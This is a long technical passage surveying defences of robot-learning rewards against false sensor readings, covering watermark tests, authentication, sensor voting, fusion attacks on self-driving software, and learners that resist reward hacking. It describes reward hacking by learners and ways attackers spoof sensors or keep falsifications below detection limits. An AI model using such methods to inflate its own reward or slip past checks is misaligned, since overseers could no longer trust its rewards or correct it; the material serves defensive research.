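A weak watermark takes time to detect. If the normal residuals have a standard deviation of σ, the random error in D is about s × σ / √N. The expected values of D for live and recorded readings are then (g × s / σ) × √N standard errors apart. If the watermark moves the readings by a tenth as much as the noise does, this gap reaches 6 standard errors after 3,600 steps. The halfway limit then gives false alarms in about 0.13% of tests on live readings and misses about 0.13% of replays. At ten readings per second, each test takes six minutes, so a shorter replay could go undetected.

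A stronger watermark shortens the test but makes control worse. In the standard model, the system responds linearly and control is penalised for squared errors and squared commands. A watermark of strength s then adds a penalty proportional to s², while the number of steps the test needs is proportional to 1/s². Doubling the watermark's strength therefore cuts the test from six minutes to 90 seconds but quadruples the added penalty. A heating system might tolerate this, but a slight tremor could make a robot fail to thread a zip tie.

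Watermarking does not detect every false reading. If somebody warms a thermometer by a constant amount, every residual rises by that amount. The increase cancels out when it is multiplied by random numbers that average zero, so D stays at g × s². An attacker who can read the commands and has a good simulator can also calculate how the readings should respond to the watermark.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already vary the robot's actions at random to explore. The host could record these variations and use them as a watermark without disturbing training any further. The test would take longer if the variations shrank as the policy improved. If the reward came from video, the host would also have to measure the arm's movements in the images, and a match would not prove that the drawer behind the arm was open.

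### The cost for a reward pipeline

There is no known documented example of a robot-learning or reward pipeline that authenticates its sensor data. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since a company could authenticate its data without publishing the fact. The components are available. ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, can optionally authenticate messages between programs, but this does not protect data on the cable between the camera and the first program. Wang and colleagues mention robotics among the applications of receivers that support OSNMA, but this does not show that anyone calculates rewards from the receivers' position readings.

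Calculating the tags can be quick. An uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 0.92 megabytes, which a processor that hashes 500 megabytes per second can process in about 2 milliseconds. A small camera chip that hashes only 20 megabytes per second would take 46 milliseconds, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second. Compressing the frame to 50 kilobytes first would reduce the chip's hashing time to 2.5 milliseconds, but the compression would also take time.

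A delay in authentication usually matters less for rewards than for steering commands. A robot braking for an obstacle cannot wait a minute for Galileo to publish a key, but a learner that receives its reward at the end of an episode could store the episode and train on it once the authentication check is complete.

Managing the keys is likely to take more work. A fleet of 16 robots with three cameras each needs 48 keys if every camera has its own. A single key for the whole fleet would be simpler, but anyone who extracted it from one camera could forge images from all of them. Staff would have to register every replacement camera and protect the private keys during repairs. The host also needs a way to check whether a key has been revoked. Galileo's guidelines, for example, require receivers to verify the status of the service at least once an hour and to contact a server after an alert.

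Revoking a camera's stolen key stops the host from accepting new frames authenticated with it, but forged episodes with valid tags may already be in the learner's memory. If the operators know when the theft happened, they can delete that camera's later episodes and restore a copy of the policy from before the theft. If they don't know, every episode from that camera is in doubt, and so is any policy trained on them.

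## When do extra sensors or independent checks help?

A camera pointed at a photograph can still sign its image correctly, so authentication misses some false readings that only other evidence can reveal. Extra sensors or a person who inspects the result can provide that evidence, but it helps only if whatever falsified the first reading has not also falsified the other evidence.

### More than twice as many sources as false ones

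Suppose n sources measure the same thing, at most q of them are false, and the correct ones all report the same value. If n is greater than 2q, the most common value is the true one, because at least n − q sources report it, which is more than q, and at most q can report a false value. If n = 2q, a false value can tie with the true one, and the readings don't show which is which.

If three drawer sensors read 10, 10 and 12 centimetres and only one is false, the majority gives the correct value, 10. If two are false and both read 12, the majority gives 12. If the two false sensors read 12 and 15, there is no majority, which at least reveals a problem. This warning can't occur when the reward can only be 0 or 1, because two false verdicts on the same episode always match.

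Correct sensors usually differ slightly because of noise, so engineers often combine their readings by taking the median. With one false sensor out of three, the median always lies within the range of the two correct readings. The average can fall outside that range. For example, if two correct sensors read 10 and a false one reads 100, the average is 40.

In November 2014, two of an Airbus A321's three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing, stuck at similar values. The flight computer was programmed to treat two similar values as correct, so it rejected the value from the third sensor, which was working. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the stuck sensors reported 4.5° when the limit at that speed was 4.2°, so an automatic protection lowered the nose. BFU, the German air accident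 investigation bureau, reports that the crew stopped the descent after about a minute and later landed safely.

Detecting a false source takes fewer sensors than correcting it. If at most q sources are false and q + 1 sources all agree, at least one of them is correct, so they all are. Two cameras can therefore protect a reward against one false camera if the learner discards every episode in which the two disagree. However, an attacker who controls one camera could make it contradict the other whenever the robot succeeds, which would withhold the reward for correct behaviour.

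### Judging a result from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues apply the counting rule to rewards. Under what they call decoupled feedback, a learner can also get information about states it is not in, which may contradict a faulty sensor. For example, a person might carefully evaluate an earlier situation, or the learner might watch an expert choose between two options. A robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could then learn in the kitchen that standing in the shower is worth nothing.

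Their Theorem 19 assumes that a learner receives corrupt information in at most q states. The learner can then find every state's true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward because fewer than half of the observations can be corrupt.

Their smallest example has two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. In the table, each pair gives the reward of state 1, then state 2, and a question mark means the learner cannot see that reward.

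| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the learner can conclude that the true rewards are (0, 1), because any others would mean that both states' observations were false, which the assumption excludes. With ordinary feedback, it can rule out only (1, 0). The theorem does not guarantee success with decoupled feedback here, because two observations are not more than 2q. The learner succeeds only because the two observations agree. If state 2 had shown (0, 0), the learner could not tell whether state 2 was worth 0 or 1.

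The guarantee of a finite time is weak in practice. The proof uses a learner that wanders at random, and its bound on the expected number of steps is

4 × D × |A|²ᴰ × |S|³

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and D the longest expected journey between two states by the best route. With ten states, four actions and D = 5, this is about 21 billion steps. A learner that planned its visits would need far fewer.

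The theorem also assumes that errors depend on where the learner is when it receives the information, not on which state it is judging. This assumption fits the misleading reflection at the drawer, because a second picture taken after the arm has moved away would show the drawer closed. It fits a decoy less well, because a model may confuse the decoy with the target from every position. Everitt and colleagues raise a similar concern about people, whose evaluations may contain systematic errors that require different assumptions.

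### How many random inspections?

A person cannot watch every episode, but can inspect a random sample. If a share f of the episodes in question are false successes, the chance that n inspections find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, n must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − f), or roughly 3/f when f is small.

| Share of false successes | Inspections needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
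| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Inspecting only episodes that the reward model scored as successes saves much of this work. In the earlier reflection example, 10% of episodes before training were real successes and 1% were false ones, so one in 11 scored successes was false. Inspecting 32 scored successes would therefore be enough, compared with 299 episodes chosen from the whole set. Training would not change that proportion, because both outcomes earn the same reward, but it would raise false successes to about 9% of all episodes, so it is better to inspect early.

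The calculation assumes that the inspector always recognises a false success. If the inspector misses half of them, a 5% share of false successes is effectively 2.5%, and 119 inspections are needed instead of 59. As with flagged episodes, the inspector should look at the drawer itself. The attacker must also not know in advance which episodes the inspector will choose. If the computer selects an episode only after recording its score, the attacker cannot behave honestly just for the inspected episodes. The robot then has to leave the drawer as it is until the computer has decided whether to select the episode.

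Inspections can also correct what the robot learns. Suppose people inspect a random fifth of the scored successes and change the reward of any false ones to 0. The average reward for a false success then falls from 1 to 0.8. With the training formula and λ = 0.2 from the reflection example, false successes make up about 3% of episodes after training instead of 9%. If inspectors instead changed the reward to −4, the average would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, and the share would fall below 0.1%. A penalty this large would do serious harm if inspectors sometimes mistook real successes for false ones.

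### What a system's dynamics add

A majority vote needs several sensors that measure the same quantity. Control engineers have extended it to sensors that measure different quantities in a system whose laws of motion they know. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe the system by

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

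Here x is the system's state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and y lists the sensor readings. The matrices A and C are known. The attacker chooses e, which can be arbitrarily large but is zero for every sensor the attacker does not control.

T rounds of readings are provably enough to recover the state despite q false sensors if and only if, for any two different starting states, more than 2q sensors would each give different readings in at least one round. If only 2q sensors could distinguish state a from state b, an attacker could split them into two groups of q. The attacker could make the first group report b when the true state was a, and the second group report a when it was b, so the readings would be the same in both cases.

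For example, suppose a cart moves at a constant unknown speed and three sensors measure its position. One round of readings gives no information about speed, but after two rounds, both position and speed can be calculated from each sensor's readings. A majority vote among the three then gives the correct values even if one sensor is false. This no longer works if a speed sensor replaces one of the position sensors, because the speed sensor can't distinguish between starting positions. If one of the two remaining position sensors has a constant offset from the beginning, there is no way to tell which one it is. The speed sensor helps only if the false position changes in a way that doesn't match the speed.

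No arrangement can tolerate false readings from half the sensors or more. Fawzi and colleagues show that "almost all" systems can tolerate any number below half, such as two out of five. They use "almost all" in the mathematical sense, meaning that a system with randomly chosen matrices would do so. But real machines often have sensors that do not respond to some quantities at all, as the cart with the speed sensor shows, so engineers have to check each design.

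The method also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, as does the more recent *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025). *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (2025) relaxes this assumption for vehicles in a convoy. It uses three copies of each important measurement and allows the attacker to switch between sensors, but only one may be false at a time.

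Finding the false sensors can take a lot of computation. The standard approach, which *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes, tries every set of sensors that might be intact. That means 167,960 sets for 20 sensors if nine may be false, and about 131 billion for 40 sensors if 19 may be false. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the mismatches instead of the number of mismatching sensors. For three sensors that measure the same thing, this method gives the median. It may tolerate fewer false sensors than a full search when some sensors respond much more strongly than others.

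Designers could use these results to protect a reward based on position, temperature or power consumption. Like the results on power grids, however, they do not apply directly to video.

### Attacks that defeat sensor fusion

Self-driving vehicles combine satellite positions, lidar and motion sensors, a process called sensor fusion. Most fusion software does not take a vote. A Kalman filter, the most common method for estimating position, gives each source a weight that depends on its reported uncertainty. If the current estimate has variance P and a new reading has variance R, the filter moves the estimate towards the reading by a fraction

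K = P / (P + R)

The filter usually rejects a reading as an outlier if it differs from the estimate by more than about 1.96 × √(P + R).

Suppose a satellite reading has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. When the filter's own estimate is accurate to 5 centimetres, K is 0.2 and the limit is 22 centimetres, so a spoofed reading can shift the estimate by at most about 4 centimetres. When the estimate is accurate only to 20 centimetres, K is 0.8 and the limit is 44 centimetres, so one spoofed reading can shift it by 35 centimetres. That reading also reduces the estimate's standard deviation to 9 centimetres, even though the estimate is now false. If the lidar is also accurate to 10 centimetres, the filter accepts a lidar reading only within 26 centimetres of the estimate, so it rejects the correct lidar position.

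Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this effect in the fusion software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. They searched for the most damaging false satellite positions in ten-second stretches of a recorded drive. Fusion gave real protection in 71% of the stretches, where even the best attack moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimetres, short of the roughly 90 needed to send the vehicle off a local road. But in 14% of the stretches, the error grew exponentially and exceeded 2 metres, because the filter and the lidar were both uncertain and the satellite signal dominated the position estimate.

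An attacker cannot predict these moments, so Shen and colleagues designed FusionRipper, an attack in which the attacker waits for them. The attacker follows the vehicle, applies a small constant offset, and increases it rapidly once the vehicle shows signs of being vulnerable. On six recordings, with the best settings for each and two minutes to attack, FusionRipper caused enough deviation to leave the road at least 97% of the time and to enter the opposite lane at least 91.3% of the time. With settings that an attacker could find in advance, the average success rates were lower, at 84.2% and 80.7% respectively.

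These tests used recorded sensor data, not a vehicle in traffic or a learned reward. But a reward calculated from the fused position would contain the same error. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes lane detection as a defence. A camera that sees the lane markings separately shows whether the vehicle has drifted sideways.

A single object can also deceive different types of sensor at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the shape of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, until fusion software failed to detect it. A change of shape affects both cameras and lidar, whereas stickers affect cameras but hardly affect lidar, and laser pulses have mainly been used against lidar.

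The objects evaded detection in more than 91% of tests on recorded driving scenes. Cao and colleagues then printed one and drove towards it with a real lidar, which missed it in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature setup with both a camera and a lidar, the attack succeeded 85–90% of the time. In a driving simulator, the vehicle hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The attacker had full knowledge of the fusion software, but objects designed for one program also worked against others about 75% of the time. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) requires less knowledge because it generates objects using only the detectors' confidence scores.

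Adding a third type of sensor makes an attack harder, but not impossible. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an object with a smooth metal surface that deflects radar, a coloured patch that misleads the camera, and reflective properties that interfere with lidar. In some systems, the attacker does not need to deceive every sensor. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) presents a camera-only attack on neural networks that combine camera and lidar data. These networks learn to combine the data from examples in which both sensors gave accurate readings, so they do not necessarily rely on the lidar when the two conflict.

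All these objects hide an obstacle or a vehicle. A reward that penalises a vehicle for approaching obstacles would then be too high, but none of the experiments produced a false success at a task such as opening a drawer.

### Faults and attacks with a common cause

Sensors of different types can still share a clock. Fusion software pairs a camera image with the lidar scan whose timestamp is closest. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, left the sensor data unchanged but falsified the timing, so that the software combined data from different moments. At ten scans per second, a one-scan delay places a car 2 metres from its true position if it is travelling at 20 metres per second. Delaying the lidar by one scan reduced a standard measure of car detection by up to 88.5%. Delaying the camera by three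 frames reduced the accuracy of tracking cars by 73%. The standard protocol for synchronising clocks inside vehicles has no built-in cryptographic authentication, so an intruder on the network can send a false time.

Electrical wiring is another connection between sensors. In *PowerRadio*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2024) sent interference through a wall socket's ground wire to sensors that shared the building's grounding. They tested 17 sensors and could produce constant offsets, repeating patterns or false pulses. The interference affected cameras and microphones up to 15 metres away. Two cameras on the same wiring are therefore less independent than they look. An attacker would still struggle to make them agree on a false scene, because different internal circuits respond differently to the same interference.

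Maintenance can also give several sensors the same fault. An Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan in 2008 during a flight to check its systems. According to BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, two of its angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving in level flight. The Flight Safety Foundation says staff had rinsed the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors. Water entered at least two of the three and later froze. The crew did not know about the blockage and lost control during low-speed checks at a relatively low altitude. Calibration can have the same effect, since three thermometers adjusted against one faulty reference will all show the same wrong temperature.

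Even a small share of faults that affect all sensors at once can limit how much extra sensors help. Suppose three sensors each give a false verdict 1% of the time, and the majority verdict is used. If the faults are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.03% of cases. If a tenth of each sensor's false verdicts instead come from a cause that affects all three, the majority is wrong in about 0.12% of cases. Adding two more sensors of the same kind would reduce the independent part almost to zero, but would leave the 0.1% from the shared cause.

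Reward models may share errors in the same way. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, training with either Robometer or RoboReward made the robot open the wrong drawer more often, so a vote between the two models might not have prevented this. Extra cameras improved several reward models in Liang and colleagues' tests, but those cameras were all working. A simple switch inside the drawer frame would have less in common with a video model than a second video model would, although a switch can also fail or be tampered with.

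### Finding the false sensor

An alarm that something is wrong does not identify which sensor to ignore. In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) falsified the readings of two of a drone's five sensors, the satellite receiver and the accelerometer, while the drone used a recovery method that ignores all five sensors after an alarm. The drone rose to 18 metres instead of 10 and, in a second attack, landed 15 metres from its destination.

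Their own system, DeLorean, works out which sensors the attack has affected. After an alarm, it examines how the errors in position, speed, orientation and other estimates have grown. It uses a factor graph, a diagram of how these quantities depend on each other, to calculate which sensors probably caused the errors. It then replaces only those sensors' readings with estimates based on earlier, trusted data. In attacks on several sensors, DeLorean identified the targeted sensors 96% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5%, and the vehicles recovered in 93% of cases. The tests used four real and two simulated vehicles.

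*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) treats detector alerts as evidence that may be wrong and actively gathers more information about which sensors to trust. In a simulated pole-balancing task with additional sensors, the method clearly outperformed existing robust estimation methods, especially when attacks were long or affected several sensors. It has not yet been tried on real vehicles.

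Neither system was designed to protect a learned reward. Doing so would in some ways be easier, because a learner can set an episode aside and score it again later from the remaining sensors, whereas a drone has to keep flying while it identifies the false sensor. Rescoring requires storing each sensor's data separately, because a single combined score cannot be corrected afterwards. DeLorean needs an initial period without attacks to collect trusted data. A learner would have no such period if someone had placed a decoy in the workspace before the first episode.

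## Can a learner cope with rewards that are partly false?

Detectors, authentication and extra sensors are meant to keep false readings away from the learner. Some will still get through, so researchers have also changed how learners use rewards. A learner can optimise less aggressively, allow for a limited amount of false reward, or test what an experience would teach it before learning from it.

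### Choosing at random among the good options

A learner that searches for the highest reward tends to find the most inflated reading. Everitt and colleagues studied a remedy called quantilisation, choosing at random among the options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. Their learner visits every state, lists those whose observed reward reaches a threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there.

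Suppose there are 100 states, at most one reading is false, and δ is 0.9. The proof assumes that high rewards are common, so at least ten states reach this threshold. In the worst case, one of the ten is false and worth nothing. The learner then has a 90% chance of picking a state worth at least 0.9, which gives an average reward of at least 0.81. It loses at most 0.19 per step, whereas a learner that always took the highest reading could lose almost everything.

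With q false readings among n states, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/n), and the loss per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

This is 0.06 when one state in 1,000 gives a false reading and 0.53 when ten in 100 do. The learner also loses reward when every reading is correct, because it settles for a good option instead of the best. With a threshold of 0.9, it loses up to 0.1 per step.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

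| Learner | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning that favours high-value actions without always taking the best | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilisation, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilisation, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilisation, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the false tile. With four goal tiles, an agent that chooses evenly among the five high readings should earn 0.72 on average, which is close to the results. With one goal tile, an agent that chooses evenly should earn 0.45 at any of the three thresholds. The results at 0.5 and 0.8 were much lower, which suggests that something in the experiment made the choice uneven. Everitt and colleagues do not explain these lower results.

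Quantilisation fails when false high readings outnumber true ones, because a random choice among them is then more likely to be false. Suppose a robot has found one grip that opens a drawer and three arm positions where a reflection makes the drawer look open. All four score 1, so a random choice among them is wrong three times out of four. This could realistically happen early in training, when real successes are rare.

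Most tasks also don't let a robot earn reward by staying in one state. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies does not solve this, since many of them may collect their reward in the same state, where the reward is false. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that makes the candidate policies earn their reward in different states, but they call it unsuitable for practical use. It has to estimate the value of every possible policy, and a grid of 25 tiles with five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ of them.

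A more practical way to optimise less hard is to penalise the learner for moving away from a trusted policy. In the earlier reflection example, raising λ from 0.2 to 1 would cut false successes from 9% of episodes to about 2%, but it would also cut real successes from 86% to 23%. To see whether a better compromise existed, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, studied four small grid tasks. They tested whether any penalty would rank a policy trained on true rewards above both the trusted policy and one that exploited false rewards. In one task, no penalty did so in any of ten runs. In the others, whether one did depended on how they turned the learner's estimates into a policy and how they measured the distance between policies.

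### Allowing for a limited amount of false reward

Corruption-robust learners assume that the attacker has a budget. According to *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021), the usual assumption is that the attacker can corrupt a limited number of episodes in any way. The two-action example, in which A truly earns 1.0 and B earns 0.6, shows how this limit can help the learner.

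Suppose the learner knows that the total distortion is at most 100 units, and ignore random noise. After n tries of each action, the difference between the two averages can be wrong by at most 100/n. The learner therefore keeps trying both actions until the observed difference is larger than that. If the attacker spends the whole budget against A, this happens when

0.4 − 100/n > 100/n

or after just over 500 tries of each action. The learner has then lost about 200 units by trying B. The same budget cost the unprotected learner 3,920 units over 10,000 rounds.

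The loss is about twice the attacker's budget, so with a budget of 2,000 units the learner would spend all 10,000 rounds comparing the actions and gain nothing from the defence. Even if nobody interferes, a learner that allows for 100 units needs 250 tries of each action and loses 100 units. If the learner allows for only 50 units and the attacker has 100, the attacker can make it wrongly reject A after 84 tries by lowering A's reward by 1.0 on each try.

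A budget makes sense for an intruder who has to alter records one by one, but not for a photograph in front of the lens, which adds false reward at every visit without further effort.

Many guarantees also assume a simple attacker. According to Park, Fazel and Dvijotham in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, research on provable robustness mostly considers someone who alters part of a dataset before training begins. If a system keeps learning, however, an attacker can watch it and respond. *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a model that adapts to the rewards in its input without changing its parameters. The model's training is meant to help it withstand false rewards that appear only after training.

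### Working backwards from the attacker's goal

Banihashem and colleagues' own defence assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the sum of squares, that puts a target policy ahead of every alternative by a margin ε. This assumption gives the defender some information about the original rewards. The defence does not assume an attack budget.

In the two-action example with ε = 0.1, the smallest change lowers A to 0.75 and raises B to 0.85. A defender who sees these values and knows how the attacker works can infer that the true rewards are 0.75 + x and 0.85 − x, where x is zero or more. Always choosing B could therefore earn very little. Always choosing A guarantees at least 0.75, but choosing each action half the time earns an average of 0.8 whatever x is. An undefended learner would choose B and earn 0.6, which is 0.4 less than A's true reward. Splitting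 choices equally halves that loss to 0.2. If the values the defender sees had not been tampered with, this defence would earn 0.05 less than always choosing B.

The loss in this example is always half the true difference between the actions, so it grows with the size of the change the attacker had to make. On a simulated chain of four states, the defence raised the true score from −0.42 to 0.03, while the best policy scored 0.34. (The caption with these figures assigns −0.42 to the falsified rewards, but the paper's other statements fit only if it is the true score.)

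If the attacker uses a larger margin than the defender allows for, the defence returns the attacker's target policy. Allowing for too large a margin can make the defender distrust correct rewards. Random noise added after the attack also weakens the defence, because it hides the exact margins the defender relies on. This is a serious problem for sensors, because someone who heats a thermometer cannot make the mathematically smallest change, and a fault has no target policy.

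In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) let the defender learn which margin to allow for. In each round, the attacker and the defender choose their settings, and the defender computes a policy from the falsified rewards. The defender then finds out how that policy scored on the true rewards and favours settings that have worked well.

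Over T rounds, the defender's total extra loss compared with the best fixed setting grows roughly with √T. With a hundred times as many rounds, the total is about ten times as large, so the average per round falls to about a tenth. This holds even if the attacker has an unlimited budget and adapts to the defence. However, the best fixed setting may itself perform badly, and the guarantee does not relate the extra loss to the amount of corruption. The defender also needs the true score after every round. A person could supply it by inspecting the drawer, but a score from the falsified camera would corrupt the choice of setting too.

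### Discarding rewards that look unusual

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) tested a much simpler defence in a simulated wireless network. The learner controlled a transmitter and a panel that reflects radio signals towards receivers, and its reward was mainly the data rate. The attacker waited until the learner was doing well, then reversed the sign of its rewards or multiplied them by a number below 1.

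The defence treats the first ten rewards as clean and calculates their average and standard deviation. It limits each later reward to the range from −2 to 2, discards it if it is too far from the average (more than one or two standard deviations, depending on the limit chosen), and updates the average with the rewards it keeps. Tashman and Cherkaoui report that this raised the data rate under the sign-reversal attack, and that the stricter limit of one standard deviation worked well. They show the improvement in a graph without stating its size. They do not report testing the defence against scaled rewards, which can stay closer to the average, or against an attacker who knew the limits it used.

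The filter could do harm in other tasks. If rewards follow a bell curve, a limit of one standard deviation discards about 32% of clean rewards. The effect would be even worse for the drawer robot. If it gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and succeeds 10% of the time, the average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Every success is then three standard deviations above the average, so the filter would discard all successes, real or false, and the robot would never learn to open the drawer.

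### Testing an experience before learning from it

The method of Opryshko and colleagues, Modification-Considering Value Learning, does not discard a reward just because it is unusual. It first estimates what the learner would do after learning from it. The learner has its own reward model, which it trains to predict rewards from past experience. When an observed reward differs from the prediction by more than a set limit, the method takes four steps:

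1. Copy the learner twice and train both copies for the same number of steps (10,000 in the simulated robot tasks). One copy uses only the stored experience, and the other also uses the new experience.
2. Run both resulting policies in a simulator from the same starting positions.
3. Score both policies with the current reward model, and add the learner's current estimate of the rewards that would follow the simulation.
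4. Store the new experience if it did not lower the score. Otherwise, discard it and restart the episode.

Suppose the drawer robot receives a reward of 1 at the spot with the misleading reflection, where its reward model predicts 0. The copy that trains on this reward learns to rest its gripper there. The current reward model predicts no reward for that, so the score falls and the method rejects the experience. The method would accept experience of a surprisingly effective new grip, as long as the reward model already predicts reward for an open drawer.

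Opryshko and colleagues tested simpler versions on a small grid task. Discarding every reward that differed strongly from the prediction kept the learner from reaching the best policy, because some of those rewards were informative. Comparing the policies after a single training step did not reliably prevent exploitation, because one step barely changes what a policy does.

The method has a guarantee if both scores are within ε of the policies' true performance. It then never admits an experience that lowers the forecast policy's true performance by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that raises it by more than 2ε. The factor of two arises because one score may be too high by ε and the other too low by ε. With an accurate simulator and enough runs, ε is at most

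(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) × largest reward error + γⁿ × largest value error

where n is the number of simulated steps, and the errors are those of the reward model and of the estimate of later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and n = 1,000, the reward error counts about 100 times and the value error hardly matters. A reward model that is wrong by up to 0.1 per step then gives a 2ε of about 20. The guarantee also covers each decision separately, so small losses could add up over many admitted experiences.

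### Two simulated sensor faults

Opryshko and colleagues tried the method on two simulated robots that earned reward mainly for running forwards. The first had four legs and a motion sensor that saturated when its feet hit the ground hard, which made the robot appear to move faster than it did. They modelled this error as a bonus of ten times the contact force whenever the force exceeded 400 and the speed exceeded 3.5.

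The other robot was a two-legged runner with an optical-flow sensor, which estimates speed from how the ground moves across its image. Such a sensor can overestimate speed when too close to the ground. Whenever the robot ran fast with its front tip below a certain height, it received a bonus that grew as the tip got lower.

An unprotected learner pursued these bonuses. On the four-legged robot, the learner's true performance, which excludes the bonus, ended below that of a learner trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that chasing hard contacts led to an unstable gait. With their method, average true performance over ten runs was comparable to that of learners trained on the true reward for both robots. The two-legged runner's average was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. But two of the ten runs with the four-legged robot and one of the ten with the runner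 ended below the worst run trained on the true reward.

A simpler method did almost as well. It trained the reward model on early data, froze it, and used its predictions instead of all later observed rewards. On average, this matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including both tasks with sensor faults, although three of the ten runs with each robot ended below the worst run on the true reward. The experiments therefore give little evidence that faults like these require testing each experience. The test mattered more in a grid task where the reward model had not learned enough from the early data, and the learner with the frozen model failed badly.

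Both faults were also large and fixed. The four-legged robot's bonus was at least 4,000 per step, while running forwards earned only a few units. The method checked a reward only if it differed from the prediction by 2 units or more. An attacker who knew this could keep each falsification below 2 units. Because the reward model keeps learning from the experience the method accepts, the attacker might also be able to raise the false reward gradually. Opryshko and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who adapts.

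A learner's observations can be false as well as its rewards. In another grid task, a bucket made every tomato plant look watered, which falsified both. The method worked only when the simulator used for scoring tracked the plants' true state. A vehicle that got both its guidance and its reward from a satellite receiver would also need a trusted source of information.

The method also needs clean data at the start. Both running robots trained for a million steps and moved at random for the first 100,000, which was unlikely to trigger the faults. A decoy already in place would spoil these data. In one grid task, 300 training steps in a safe version were enough for every run to avoid the false reward. Without that training, the method did no better than an unprotected learner.

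Training took three times as long for the four-legged robot (206 minutes instead of 68) and 4.2 times as long for the runner. A physical robot could not perform the test by trial and error, because each test runs two policies 100 times each for up to 1,000 steps. At 20 steps per second, that could take almost three hours. The robot would need a simulator of its surroundings, and Opryshko and colleagues tried a learned simulator only in one small grid task.

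### Repairing the damage after discovery

If a defence fails and someone later discovers the tampering, the operators have to repair the learner as well as the sensor. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, survey defences such as robust training and attack detection, but their summary of the field does not mention recovery. The way learners store and use rewards suggests this procedure:

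1. Pause training and save the current data.
2. Use inspections, maintenance records and other sensors to estimate when the false readings began and ended.
3. Rescore the affected episodes from readings that are still trustworthy, and remove any that cannot be rescored.
4. Restore the policy, the value estimates and any reward model that kept learning from copies made before the affected period, then retrain on the corrected data.

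This works only if the operators have kept the raw sensor recordings and regular copies of the learner.

Rescoring also keeps more information than deletion. In the two-action example, the attacker lowered 200 of A's rewards by 0.5. Correcting them restores A's average to 1.0 at once, while deleting them means the learner has to try A again.

The training formula gives an idea of when retraining should work. In the reflection example, if the false successes earned a reward of 0 after the first round of training, another round with λ = 0.2 would reduce them from 9% to less than 0.1%.

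Recovery is harder if the attack has almost eliminated the correct behaviour. If real successes have fallen to 0.01% of attempts, one round of training on correct rewards raises them to only 1.5%, although a second raises them to about 69%. If they had fallen to zero, they would stay there, which is a strong reason to start again from a copy of the learner made before the attack.

No known experiment has falsified the sensors behind a learned reward, corrected the records, retrained the learner and measured what remained of the effect. The closest evidence is *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021). Learners first trained for 1,000 episodes to reach a goal on a 20-by-20 grid. An attacker then reversed the sign of the goal reward in 30% of cases. Performance fell sharply. It later recovered in part for some learners that explored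 little, but none returned to its original level. The attack continued throughout, so the experiment shows how well learners coped with false rewards, but not whether clean rewards would have repaired the policy.

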